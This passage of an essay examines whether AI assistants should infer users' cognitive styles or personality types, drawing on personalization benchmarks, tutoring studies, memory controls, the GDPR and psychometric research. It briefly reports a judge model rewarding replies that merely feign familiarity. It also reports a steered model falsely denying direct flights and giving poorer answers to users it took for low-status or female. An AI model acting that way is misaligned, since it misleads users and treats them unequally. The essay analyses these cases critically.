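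A vector **a** describes how a user writes, and a random matrix **C** turns it into preferences **p** = **Ca**, which give how much the user wants or dislikes each quality in an answer. A judge scores how strongly the answer shows each quality, and the model's reward is the sum of those scores weighted by **p**. Each entry of **C** is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a model that gives enthusiastic users persuasive answers regardless of **C** has an expected reward of zero across runs. Any bias in the judge's scores averages out for the same reason.

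Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A language model judging personalization scored the resulting replies more than twice as high as ordinary ones. Benchmarks that rely on such judges could easily reward the appearance of familiarity.

The best method on APM used a classifier trained to predict a user's main preference from their earlier messages, then turned the prediction into a style instruction. With the Qwen-3.5-27B model, the personalized answer beat the ordinary one for about 64% of users, excluding ties. Retrieving summaries of similar users' preferences raised the average score less than a quarter as much.

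These results only partly support adapting without types. The systems learned from feedback how users' writing relates to their preferences, which is better than assuming a link. But they then inferred new users' preferences from how those users wrote, which is close to what an assistant does when it calls Colin analytical. The benchmark also guarantees that a link exists. If the way real people write doesn't reliably predict what they like to read, even a system that does very well on APM couldn't infer their preferences from their writing.

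### Whether adaptive tutors have been shown to teach

There is little direct evidence that language models adapt to what people know in a way that helps them learn, though the idea sounds sensible. A complete case for adaptation would have to connect four steps: the tutor estimates what the student knows, uses that estimate to choose what to do, follows an explicit teaching approach, and produces a measurable result. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) examined 88 studies of conversational tutors and recorded which parts of this process each one included.

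| What the study included | Number of studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching approach | 62 |
| An explicit estimate of the student's state | 20 |
| An action that depends on that estimate | 14 |
| A later outcome for the student or the task | 34 |
| All four of these | 9 |
| A direct measure of human learning | 10 |
| A test of delayed retention or transfer to new material | 1 |

The outcome in those nine studies could be task performance rather than learning, so they do not necessarily all show that adaptation helps people learn. Adak and colleagues also warn against reading the low numbers as failures, since many of the 88 papers aimed to improve how student knowledge is estimated or how tutors are graded. It would be unfair to expect a classroom trial from each of them.

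An AI tutor may barely use the information it has about a student. Adak and colleagues describe one study in which language models responded only weakly to students' errors, and another in which models that were supposed to speak Spanish at a learner's level drifted from that level as the conversation went on. They argue that researchers should test directly whether a tutor uses its information, by changing the information it has about the student and checking whether its teaching changes.

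The evidence in favor is encouraging but limited. In a five-month trial in high schools, one system chose the difficulty of practice problems based on how students interacted with it. Those students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who followed a fixed sequence. Other controlled studies found gains from tutors that adapted to students or used a carefully structured teaching method. Another tutor made students more engaged but gave them no significant short-term advantage over reading. Adak and colleagues conclude that these tutors can teach, but that the results depend on how the tutors are structured, whether students engage with them and how researchers measure learning.

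At least some of the gains in these studies came from responding to students' performance, which supports adapting to what a person knows rather than to a type. But a good teaching structure can help everyone without any adaptation, and most of the studies cannot separate the two effects. An assistant that asks every borrower to estimate their highest payment before signing might do more good than one that carefully adjusts its vocabulary.

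### When judgements of knowledge are wrong or patronizing

An assistant can misjudge what a person knows as easily as it can misjudge their style. It can't tell from Colin's brevity whether he has heard of a rate cap, and Ruth might have worked in a bank for twenty years and still worry about her own loan. If the assistant mistakes her worry for ignorance, it will explain what interest is when she already knows. Such mistakes can also depend on a user's social background, since some models give worse answers to users who seem less educated.

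A guideline in the 2025 Model Spec told models to help "without over-explaining or diagnosing". Its example was a user who praises Massachusetts as a favourite state and gets a reminder that it is technically a commonwealth. That case is easy because the correction is useless to everyone. Deciding whether to define a rate cap is harder, because the definition is essential to some people and useless to others.

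The best reply to this objection is that an assistant can test a judgement about knowledge. Tutoring software has long used a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing, which keeps a running probability that a student has mastered each skill. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40% chance that Ruth understands rate caps, and it asks her for the highest rate she could pay under a two-point cap. Assume that people who understand caps answer correctly 90% of the time, and that people who don't understand them guess correctly 20% of the time. If she gets it right, the probability becomes

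(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If she gets it wrong, the estimate falls to about 8%. The full method also allows for the chance that she has learned something since the last question. There is no similar way to test a guess that she is an intuitive thinker.

Even a 75% chance that Ruth understands the term may not justify leaving out the definition. Suppose an unnecessary definition wastes five seconds of an expert's time, while a missing one confuses a novice for a minute. By the same break-even rule as for guesses about style, leaving it out is better on average only if that chance is above 60/65, or about 92%. A second correct answer would raise it to 93%, which is just enough. But few people would put up with two quiz questions before getting mortgage advice, and the questions could be more patronizing than the definition.

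The assistant can often state its assumption instead of quizzing the user. OpenAI recommended this in its 2025 document for cases where a question would be a nuisance. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. An assistant could likewise give Colin the comparison, mention briefly that a cap limits how far the rate can rise, and offer more detail. The mention would help a novice know what to ask about while taking an expert only a second or two to read.

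### When knowledge and style are hard to separate

The other objection is that the distinction may not hold in practice. People who enjoy effortful thinking probably learn more about many subjects, and someone practiced at reading tables may both prefer them and understand them better. A language model could also represent a user's expertise, education and writing style as a single pattern, which could influence the answer regardless of what the designer calls it.

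This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a strict rule, but the two descriptions still lead to different behaviour. An assistant that concludes Colin knows about mortgages has no reason to leave out definitions when he asks about his blood pressure, but one that concludes he is analytical may well leave them out. New evidence should also affect the two conclusions differently. One confused question about refinancing should immediately lower the assistant's estimate of his knowledge, but it would be weak evidence about a supposedly stable style.

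Auditors could use these differences to find out what an assistant is responding to. They could rewrite Colin's message as four chatty paragraphs with the same figures and evidence of expertise. If the assistant starts defining a rate cap, it is reacting to the way he writes. They could then keep his clipped style but add a sentence showing that he has misunderstood how variable rates work. An assistant that adapts to knowledge should explain more, while one that has classified him as "analytical" might just send another table.

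Some cases will remain ambiguous no matter how many tests the assistant applies, and then it should act on the narrower conclusion because that is safer. If it wrongly assumes Colin is a mortgage expert, the mistake affects only his mortgage answers, and his next question will probably reveal it.

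## The case for letting the user decide

The third view is that an assistant should give everyone the same default and change it only on request or based on a profile that the user can see and correct. Colin and Ruth would get the same comparison of the two loans, including the highest payment on the variable one. Colin could then ask for a table, and Ruth could ask for a slower explanation. If the assistant kept a note that Ruth dislikes tables, she could read it and delete it.

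The default covers how the assistant answers, and the assistant would still take account of everything in the question, such as Ruth's plan to sell the house in four years. This view differs from the previous one in cases like the borrower with the "2/2/5 ARM". An assistant that adapts to what users know drops the definitions as soon as she uses the jargon. An assistant that leaves the choice to her includes a short definition until she says she doesn't need it, which wastes a few seconds of her time but doesn't depend on a guess.

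### Authority, consent, correction and predictability

People normally have some authority over how others describe them. If a bank clerk wrote "emotional" in Ruth's file, she would have reason to complain even if the word was fair, because it could affect how the next clerk treated her and she had no chance to respond. This authority has limits, since a doctor doesn't have to accept a patient's self-diagnosis. But the doctor can point to a test result, while an assistant that labels Ruth "intuitive" has nothing comparable to show her.

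Consent is a separate reason to let the user decide. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Ruth wrote four paragraphs to get advice about a loan, which is hardly specific agreement to a psychological assessment. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a separate program had inferred from their chat histories. Participants made a similar distinction, generally resisting conclusions drawn from text they had entered to get a task done. For example, the program listed acting as a personal interest of one participant, who had brainstormed about it for a business course.

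A visible profile also lets people correct only the errors they recognize. Ruth knows whether she is a nurse, but she may not know any better than the assistant whether she is an intuitive thinker. A profile is therefore easier to correct if it contains statements such as "wants the worst case in figures", which she can confirm or reject immediately.

Finally, people can rely on an assistant more easily if they know what will change its answers. Suppose Ruth asks about rate caps in March and gets a much shorter answer to the same question in June. She'll know why if she changed a setting, but if the assistant adapted silently, she can't tell whether the rules on caps have changed or only its guess about her. One customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* describes using ChatGPT's saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and finding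 the move to automatic summaries disruptive. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that some people treat memory as instructions that should stay as they left them.

### The controls available in 2026

The simplest control is a written instruction. ChatGPT's custom instructions let users specify what the assistant should know and how it should reply, so Colin could write "figures first, no preamble" and never have to repeat it. Tone presets, such as ChatGPT's menu of base styles, take even less effort, but a preset that suits a mortgage question may be wrong for a conversation about a bereavement.

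OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that ChatGPT continually updates from past chats and other sources, which can include files and connected email. Where the controls are available, users can correct the summary, delete it, or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. ChatGPT may also list, under a reply, the chats or memories that contributed to it. Users who want none of this can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized".

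These controls don't quite give the user a profile they can see and correct. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details and that the sources may not show every factor behind a reply. Ruth could read every line and still not know whether a guess about her style had shaped an answer. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something doesn't delete the original, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. In *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, another forum post, a user reports that the summary didn't appear to change after they tried to update it.

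According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company also trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. This might not stop ChatGPT from remembering a supposed cognitive style, which most people wouldn't consider sensitive in the way a diagnosis is.

An assistant can ask a clarifying question, such as whether Ruth wants the worst case in figures, without storing a profile of her. But she has to answer it, and an assistant that asked about tone, length and format before every reply would be exhausting.

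### The 2024 dashboard

Memory controls cover stored notes, but not the information about a user in a model's internal activity. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early prototype that let people see and change how a model internally represented their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The prototype used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

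They first needed conversations with users whose characteristics they knew. Unable to find a suitable collection, they had language models play the users and generated about 13,900 conversations. They then trained probes to recognize each category from the model's internal activity, which at any one layer is a list of 5,120 numbers, **x**. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

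p = σ(**x** · **θ**),

where **θ** is the list of weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On generated conversations that they had kept out of training, the best probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time.

To change the model's picture of the user, Chen and colleagues replaced **x** with **x** + N**v**, where **v** is a direction associated with a category, such as "university-educated", and N sets the strength of the change. They did this in ten layers for every word of the reply. To test the method, they generated pairs of answers to 30 questions for each characteristic, steering the model in opposite directions for the two answers. GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which kind of user at least 93% of the time. Some effects were troubling. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the model initially offered both direct and connecting flights,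 but after being steered towards low socioeconomic status it claimed there were no direct flights.

The dashboard sat beside the chat and showed the model's leading estimate for each characteristic, with a confidence percentage. Each characteristic started as "unknown". Users could correct a wrong estimate by pinning a category at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot would then rewrite its answer.

Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each used a plain chatbot, one with the display, and one with both the display and the controls. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education matched what participants had reported 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was about 70% for men and 59% for women. Participants strongly wanted to see the user model (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.0), although five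 said that seeing the guesses was uncomfortable.

The controls also exposed biases that the researchers had not expected. One man who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got only eight days after setting his status to low. Three participants received more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also got better answers that way and was sad that the settings that produced them did not match who she was. People tended to trust the chatbot more when its picture of them was correct, but discoveries like hers reduced that trust.

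Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and they used the dashboard for a single session, so novelty may explain some of their enthusiasm. It is also unclear how far the results apply to cognitive style. A man can tell at once that the dashboard is wrong if it labels him female, but Colin would have no correct position to find on a dial running from analytical to intuitive. He could still try different settings and keep the answer he liked best, but then the dial would only be a way to choose a format, despite its psychological name.

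### Later work on visible user models

Neplenbroek and colleagues identified a weakness in the dashboard's training data: the simulated users had revealed their identity mostly through stereotypes, so it was unclear how much the probes were detecting identity and how much they were detecting stereotypical topics. They built 14,000 conversations that controlled the two separately. In all three models they tested, stereotypical topics could lead the model to assume a gender that contradicted what the user had said. Shifting the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, much as the dashboard did, countered the effect. This is a problem for anyone who relies on written profiles, because the model's internal representation of a user may be wrong even when the profile is correct.

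The 18 participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues judged 215 inferences, including some about goals, relationships and psychological traits. They considered 77% accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The least welcome inferences were both intrusive and surprising. Participants saw little use in the system having 23 of the 166 inferences they rated as accurate. When an inference bothered them, some wanted to correct it and others wanted to restrict who could use it. Participants also objected to the system drawing lasting conclusions from a single remark.

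These results don't support a blanket objection to inference. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve later conversations (3.75 out of 5), and much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58). One participant, however, found visible recommendations less intrusive than an assistant "changing how it talks to you", which is what tailoring by style would do. The researchers' own program made the inferences, so the study doesn't show what ChatGPT had inferred about anyone.

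*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would combine the two approaches. It would show users an interpretation of the model's internal picture of them and the passages that led to it. If a model had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom mentioned once, the user could suppress that inference and compare the answers with and without it. Latent Mirror is an untested design idea, and it would depend on interpreting a model's internal activity well enough for ordinary people to rely on the result.

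### An inferred style under the GDPR

European law already gives people some control over profiles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour. Cognitive style isn't among the listed examples, but they are only illustrative, so an assistant that labels an identifiable user "intuitive" is almost certainly profiling her. An assistant isn't profiling her when it shortens a reply because she asked for a short one. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, so it would cover Ruth if she lived in Dublin and used an American assistant.

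It is less clear which rights she would have over the label. Many GDPR rights fit data that people supply better than conclusions that companies draw. Custers and Vrabec (2024) examined the rights one by one in *Tell me something new*, relying mainly on how each is worded.

| Right | Inferred data, such as a score for style | A category, such as "intuitive" |
|---|---|---|
| To see it | Partly | Partly |
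| To correct it | No | No |
| To have it erased | Yes | No |
| To object to its use | Yes | Yes |

Access is only partial because a company may have trade secrets to protect. Regulators have read the law more generously, so that Ruth could find out which categories the company had placed her in and would have the right to correct the profile as well as the data behind it. The disagreement matters especially for cognitive style, because she might struggle to prove that "intuitive" was inaccurate even if she had the right to correct it.

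Objecting avoids that problem, since Ruth wouldn't have to show that the label was wrong. But whether she can object depends on the company's legal grounds for using her data. The right covers processing in the public interest, under official authority or for someone's legitimate interests, according to *The right to object to processing of personal data* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If the company relied on legitimate interests, Ruth could object for reasons to do with her own situation, and it would have to stop unless it had compelling grounds to continue. If it relied on her consent, she could withdraw her consent. If it used the label to market loans to her, it would have to stop as soon as she objected.

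The GDPR has stricter rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing Ruth a mortgage would qualify, but giving her paragraphs instead of a table would not. An inference that she has an anxiety disorder could count as health data, which has extra protection.

All of these rights are easier to apply to a stored note than to a pattern that exists only while a model writes one reply. The law may also change. In October 2026, EU member states agreed on a negotiating position on GDPR amendments and wanted to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

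### "I'm an INTJ, answer accordingly"

Suppose a user asks the mortgage question and adds, "I'm an INTJ, answer accordingly." INTJ (introverted, intuitive, thinking, judging) is one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types, whose scientific basis is doubtful. The assistant can honour the request without believing that the user belongs to a type, because anyone who wants a brisk, logical answer is entitled to one.

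The request is hard to interpret. "Thinking" might suggest that the user wants figures, but "intuitive", in Myers-Briggs terms, means preferring patterns and possibilities to concrete details, and no type indicates how long an answer should be. The user presumably has an idea of how an INTJ likes to read, but the assistant can only guess what it is. A sensible reply would give the recommendation first, then brief reasons, and mention that the assistant took the request to mean a direct answer without small talk. A user who wanted a long strategic analysis could then say so in a few words.

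The figures and the advice should stay the same. The assistant still has to give the highest possible payment and ask whether the user's income is steady. It shouldn't assume that an INTJ can tolerate risk, or skip asking how a partner would cope with higher payments because INTJs supposedly care less about feelings. Either would let an unsupported claim affect the substance of the advice.

When a user mentions being an INTJ and nothing important depends on it, the assistant doesn't need to lecture them about personality testing. But if the user asks which loan is better for an INTJ, the assistant should explain that personality type doesn't bear on the choice and discuss savings, income and plans to move instead.

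If an assistant remembers anything about a user's style, it should remember a preference such as "likes the conclusion first" rather than a label such as "INTJ". A stored label could make its replies colder when the same person asks about a death in the family. Users who want the label in their profile can add it as their own self-description, which the assistant uses only to decide how to present its answers.

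Assistants still shouldn't doubt everything people say about themselves. If someone says they are diabetic and asks for a recipe, the assistant should take their word for it, because wrongly doubting them could harm them. But treating the INTJ claim as a preference about format doesn't harm the user, even if the claim is true.

### People who never open the settings

A control helps only those who use it, and many people leave defaults alone. The earlier example, in which a good fit saves ten seconds and a wrong guess wastes thirty, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If a share u of users choose a setting that suits them, settings save an average of 10u seconds per person. Guessing for everyone with accuracy p saves 40p − 30 seconds. Guessing is therefore better when

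p > 0.75 + 0.25u.

The guesses have to be right more than 77.5% of the time if 10% of people choose a setting, and more than 87.5% of the time if half do. Low uptake therefore strengthens the case for inference, though nobody can calculate how often guesses about cognitive style are right without a sound way of finding out a person's style. Low uptake also makes the default more important. If most borrowers will never ask for the maximum payment, the default answer has to include it.

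Self-descriptions can also be wrong, but the INTJ example shows that this is often harmless, because someone who asks for tables usually knows that they want tables. Requests, like choices between answers, are a less reliable guide to how deep an answer should go and what it should say. For example, a user who always asks for reassurance may never see the figure that should worry them. Inferring the user's style wouldn't necessarily work better, since it relies on much the same evidence.

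The hardest problem is that settings favour confident users. In the dashboard study, the guesses were less accurate for women, so women had more to correct. One participant pointed out that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to set their own status to "low". Monteiro and colleagues recognize that reviewing each inference takes effort. Their participants rated their own familiarity with AI at an average of 4.3 out of 5. Neither study provides much evidence about people who find a settings menu intimidating.

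Designers can reduce this disadvantage by putting choices in the conversation. A line at the end of the answer Ruth receives could offer the same explanation with a worked example, or at half the length. She wouldn't have to find a menu, know what kind of thinker she is or describe herself as bad with numbers. She would still have to ask, and some people are too embarrassed to admit, even to a machine, that they didn't follow the first explanation.

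## Whether cognitive styles and personality types are sound measures

An assistant that labels one user analytical and another intuitive is guessing, from a few messages, at something psychologists have tried to measure directly for more than seventy years. Their tests have large advantages over the assistant, because everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions and researchers can retest people to see whether the results change. If styles are hard to measure even then, nobody can check whether the assistant's guess is right.

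### Field dependence

Herman Witkin, an American psychologist, developed the oldest of these measures. In his rod-and-frame test, a person sits in a dark room facing a glowing rod inside a glowing square frame. The experimenter tilts both, and the person says how to turn the rod until it stands upright. The score is how many degrees the rod ends up from vertical. Witkin called people field dependent if they relied on the surroundings and left the rod leaning with the frame, and field independent if they ignored the frame and got the rod nearly vertical.

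Witkin's embedded-figures test, from 1950, asks people to find a simple shape, such as a triangle, inside a complicated drawing. According to *The Leuven Embedded Figures Test (L-EFT)*, people who did well on it also tended to do well on the other test, and Witkin took this as a sign of a single style. But the correlation averages only about 0.5, which is modest for two tests that supposedly measure the same thing.

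According to Witkin's theory, field-independent people are good at analysis, and field-dependent people are good at reading faces and remembering social information. But neither test includes anything that field-dependent people do better. A child who can't find the triangle gets a low score, and that score is the only evidence that the child is field dependent, just as a low score on an ability test is evidence of low ability. To show a difference in style, researchers would also need a task on which the children who missed the triangle did better than those who found it.

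Weisz, O'Neill and O'Neill (1975), in *Field Dependence-Independence on the Children's Embedded Figures Test*, asked whether the test measures "Cognitive Style or Cognitive Level". Later studies of school achievement suggest that "level" is the better answer. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive style and Students’ academic achievement*, combined 42 studies of 9,838 primary and secondary pupils and found that field-independent pupils did better, with an average correlation of 0.308. One of their checks suggested that studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.225.

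If two scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of r means that someone in the top half on one has this chance of being in the top half on the other:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A field-independent pupil therefore has about a 57% chance of being in the top half at school using the corrected figure, or 60% using the uncorrected one.

Even that may overstate the link with schoolwork. Some of the achievement measures in the analysis were jigsaw puzzles, mental rotation and attention tests, which have much in common with finding hidden shapes. The correlation was 0.31 for mathematics and 0.30 for science, but only 0.20 for languages. Of the 106 results, 102 came from tests that use hidden shapes and none came from the rod-and-frame test.

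The choice of test matters, because the rod-and-frame test has much less to do with intelligence than the embedded-figures test. *Field dependence-independence and academic achievement*, a study by Tinajero and Paramo, used both tests with 408 pupils aged 13 to 16. Xie and colleagues report that, after adjustment for scores on an intelligence test, the embedded-figures test still predicted achievement but the rod-and-frame test did not. This suggests that finding hidden shapes involves more than general intelligence, although one intelligence test can't capture every relevant ability. The rod-and-frame result is a problem for Witkin's theory, because that test looks more like a measure of style and yet did not predict achievement.

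### Reflective and impulsive tempo

In 1964, Jerome Kagan, another American psychologist, introduced the Matching Familiar Figures Test, which scores speed as well as accuracy. A child looks at a picture, such as a teddy bear, and picks out the one exact copy from among several similar pictures. Researchers record how long the child takes to make a first choice and how many errors the child makes. They usually split both scores at the group's median. Slow children with few errors count as reflective, and fast children with many errors count as impulsive.

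Tempo is more plausibly a style than field dependence is, because people can trade speed for accuracy, and hurrying is sometimes the right decision. But errors depend on skill as well as caution. A child who can't see the difference between two bears will make mistakes at any speed. The classification also leaves out children who are fast and accurate or slow and inaccurate, often about a third of the group, and their results look most like differences in ability. Weisz and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had found it difficult to separate tempo from ability.

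The error score was also unreliable in Kagan's original version, which had only 12 items. Cairns and Cammock produced a more reliable 20-item version in 1978. Children with impulsive scores have often had attention problems and weaker reading, but a test that partly measures ability would likely show the same pattern.

### Riding's Cognitive Styles Analysis

Richard Riding, a British psychologist, designed his computerized Cognitive Styles Analysis to avoid the ability problem by comparing people with themselves. The test divides a person's average time on one kind of task by their average time on another, so someone who is quick at everything can get the same score as someone who is slow at everything.

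The test covers two dimensions. For the verbal-imagery dimension, people judge 48 statements true or false. Half are about categories, such as whether two things are the same type, and half are about colour. Riding assumed that people who think in pictures would be relatively quick on the colour statements, and people who think in words on the category statements. For the wholist-analytic dimension, people judge whether two complex figures are identical, then whether a complex figure contains a simple shape. "Wholists" should be relatively quick at the first task and "analytics" at the second, which is similar to Witkin's hidden triangle task.

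People's scores on the Cognitive Styles Analysis change a lot between sittings. Rezaei and Katz (2004), in *Evaluation of the reliability and validity of the cognitive styles analysis*, tested three groups twice, a week or a month apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.42 to 0.55 for the wholist-analytic dimension and 0.30 to 0.45 for verbal-imagery. Austin, Peterson and Deary (2003), in *The reliability of Ridings Cognitive Style Analysis test*, had 50 people take the original test and a parallel version, then repeat both about a week later. They reported correlations from 0.07 to 0.36.

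A single interruption can easily distort a ratio of two reaction times. Suppose Ruth averages two seconds on both the 24 category statements and the 24 colour statements, for a ratio of 1. If the doorbell rings during one category statement and delays her answer by six seconds, her category average rises to 2.25 seconds and her ratio to about 1.13. In the first group that Rezaei and Katz tested, the standard deviation of this ratio was about 0.22, so the delay would move her score more than half a standard deviation towards thinking in pictures.

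The retest figures also limit how often the test could be right. Even if the dimension is real and the test measures only that dimension plus random noise, scores correlate with people's true positions at only the square root of the reliability. For verbal-imagery in the first group, the reliability of 0.35 gives a correlation of 0.59, and by the same formula as before, the test would put about 70% of people in the correct half. In the earlier time-saving example, tailoring needed guesses that were right more than 75% of the time. Even with a purpose-built test, only the highest of the six reliabilities that Rezaei and Katz found would meet that requirement, at about 77%.

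Riding objected to the critics' sample size, the kind of people they tested, the interval between sittings and their use of what he regarded as a different test. Austin, Peterson and Deary (2003) replied in *On the assessment of cognitive style: four red herrings* that the first three objections were incorrect and the fourth was disingenuous. Riding had recommended waiting six months to a year between sittings, presumably so that people would forget the items. Rezaei and Katz got their highest reliabilities after a month, but they had also told that group that speed mattered, so the longer gap may not be the reason.

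The same noise weakens Riding's evidence for validity. He reported that his scores were unrelated to intelligence and personality, as a measure of style alone should be. But unreliable scores correlate weakly with everything, so this doesn't show much. Rezaei and Katz admired the theory behind the test and wanted a revised version, but they concluded that the existing one was too unreliable to base customized instruction on.

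### What Coffield and colleagues found

Coffield, Moseley and colleagues (2004) reviewed models of learning style for a British research centre in *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning*. They identified 71 models, using the term broadly enough to include cognitive styles and the Myers-Briggs types. They examined 13 closely, including Riding's test, looking at where each theory came from, what its developers claimed about reliability and validity, and whether independent researchers had confirmed those claims or found any effect on teaching.

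The instruments varied enormously in quality. Coffield and colleagues recommended that teachers and researchers stop using some of the best-known ones because of their low reliability, poor validity and negligible effect on teaching. In *Revealing figures behind the styles* (2004), Coffield wrote that independent research had not adequately validated any of the most popular instruments. Part of the problem was commercial, since some developers did the research on tests they were also selling. The field also produced many small studies that seldom built on one another.

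The review lists about thirty pairs of opposites, including convergers and divergers, activists and reflectors, and "non-committers versus plungers". Several probably overlap, but nobody had worked out which. People still took the labels seriously. One able student told a conference, perhaps ironically, that there was no point in her reading a book because she had tested as a "low auditory, kinaesthetic learner".

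The instrument with the best psychometric credentials was Allinson and Hayes's Cognitive Style Index, a questionnaire about how people make decisions at work. It measures intuition and analysis, the same contrast that the assistant applied to Colin and Ruth. Researchers disagree about whether it should produce one score or two. On a single scale, being more analytical makes Colin less intuitive, but on two scales he could be high on both. Epstein and colleagues (1996) measured the two separately, in *Individual Differences in Intuitive–Experiential and Analytical–Rational Thinking Styles*, and found them almost unrelated. If so, an assistant that correctly inferred that Colin likes figures would still be wrong to withhold stories from him for that reason.

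### The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is far better known than any of these. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers developed it in the 1940s from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. Its questions produce four scores, and each score becomes one of two letters:

- extraversion or introversion (E or I), according to where people get their energy
- sensing or intuition (S or N), according to whether they trust concrete facts or patterns and possibilities
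- thinking or feeling (T or F), according to whether they decide by logic or by values and effects on people
- judging or perceiving (J or P), according to whether they like things settled or open

The four scores are reasonably reliable. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between sittings up to 15 weeks apart, far better than Riding's test. For an earlier edition, the correlations fell to between 0.57 and 0.81 after four years. In *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator* (2025), Erford, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 193 studies and found that internal consistency, the extent to which answers to questions on the same scale agree, was also high, at 0.845 to 0.921. The review included no retest studies from outside the publisher's manual, though the Myers & Briggs Foundation says the review missed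 several from the early 2000s.

The problem comes when the scores are turned into letters. Suppose the thinking-feeling score runs from −30 for strong feeling to +30 for strong thinking, with the cut at zero. Colin scores +25, Ruth +1 and her sister −1. Ruth gets the same letter as Colin, who is 24 points away, and the opposite letter from her sister, who is two points away. If Ruth took the test again on another day, she could easily score as a feeling type.

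A small chance of change in each letter adds up across all four. If each letter stayed the same on retest 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole type would stay the same 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about a third of people would get a new type. According to the publisher, only about half of people get the same four letters on retest, which corresponds to about 84% for each letter.

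This is roughly the result to expect from splitting good continuous scores into two categories. Putting the publisher's retest correlations into the formula above gives an 80% to 83% chance of keeping each letter and about a 44% chance of keeping all four. The actual result is slightly better, perhaps because real scores don't follow a perfect bell curve centred on the cutoff.

The company replies that half of people keeping the same type is eight times the 6.25% that random assignment to sixteen types would produce, that 90% of people keep at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one that was least clear. These points are all true, but beating random assignment is a low standard, and the third means that people near the cutoff don't clearly belong on either side. The company also fairly points out that nobody expects other personality tests to reproduce a whole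 profile. Those tests would do no better by that standard, but they don't usually sort people into types.

Evidence about what the types predict is mixed. The publisher says employers shouldn't use the test for hiring, and that there are no meaningful studies of whether it predicts job performance. It also quotes a summary that describes the relationship between type and overall job satisfaction as "equivocal", though some studies suggest that people whose type is rare in an occupation are less satisfied there. In a survey, 82% of people who remembered taking the test called it at least moderately useful, but people can find a description useful even if it is inaccurate.

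In a more direct test, 1,886 people rated how well several type descriptions fitted them. On average, people of every type rated their own type's description highest, so the descriptions are not interchangeable, as horoscopes are. The effect was small for two types, including INTJ. The result is also partly circular, because someone who reports liking quiet evenings on a questionnaire will probably agree with a description of a person who likes them.

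### Types against dimensions

A sharp cutoff would be reasonable if people fell into two distinct kinds, the way they fall into distinct blood groups. Scores with a single peak in the middle make this less likely but don't rule it out, because two overlapping groups can combine to form one peak. Psychologists therefore use taxometrics, a family of statistical methods that test for hidden categories using several measurements at once.

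One of these methods uses three signs of the supposed type, such as talking a lot, seeking company and disliking solitude. Researchers rank people by how much they talk, divide the ranking into slices, and calculate how closely the other two signs are related within each slice. If there are two kinds of people, each end consists almost entirely of one kind, and the two signs are nearly unrelated there. The middle slices contain both kinds, so people who seek company are also more likely to dislike solitude, and the relationship is strongest there. If there is only a continuous trait, the relationship is about the same in every slice.

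*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles on personality and mental disorder. Findings supporting dimensions outnumbered those supporting categories by five to one. The most plausible categories included autism and problem gambling, but the findings on ordinary personality as a whole gave no support for types.

Gerlach and colleagues (2018) analysed questionnaires from about 1.5 million people and reported four personality types. These types are regions where particular combinations of traits are somewhat more common than chance would predict, and many people fall between them. This finding is compatible with continuous traits, and it gives an assistant no reason to treat someone near the edge of a region as a typical member.

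### The Big Five and need for cognition

Most personality researchers use five continuous traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Myers-Briggs scales overlap with four of them. The Myers-Briggs Company reports correlations, ignoring sign and corrected for unreliability, of 0.79 between extraversion-introversion and extraversion, 0.65 between sensing-intuition and openness, 0.53 between judging-perceiving and conscientiousness, and 0.42 between thinking-feeling and agreeableness. Nothing in the Myers-Briggs model corresponds to neuroticism, which includes a tendency to worry. The worry that stands out most in Ruth's message may not be a lasting trait, but if it is, the model would miss it.

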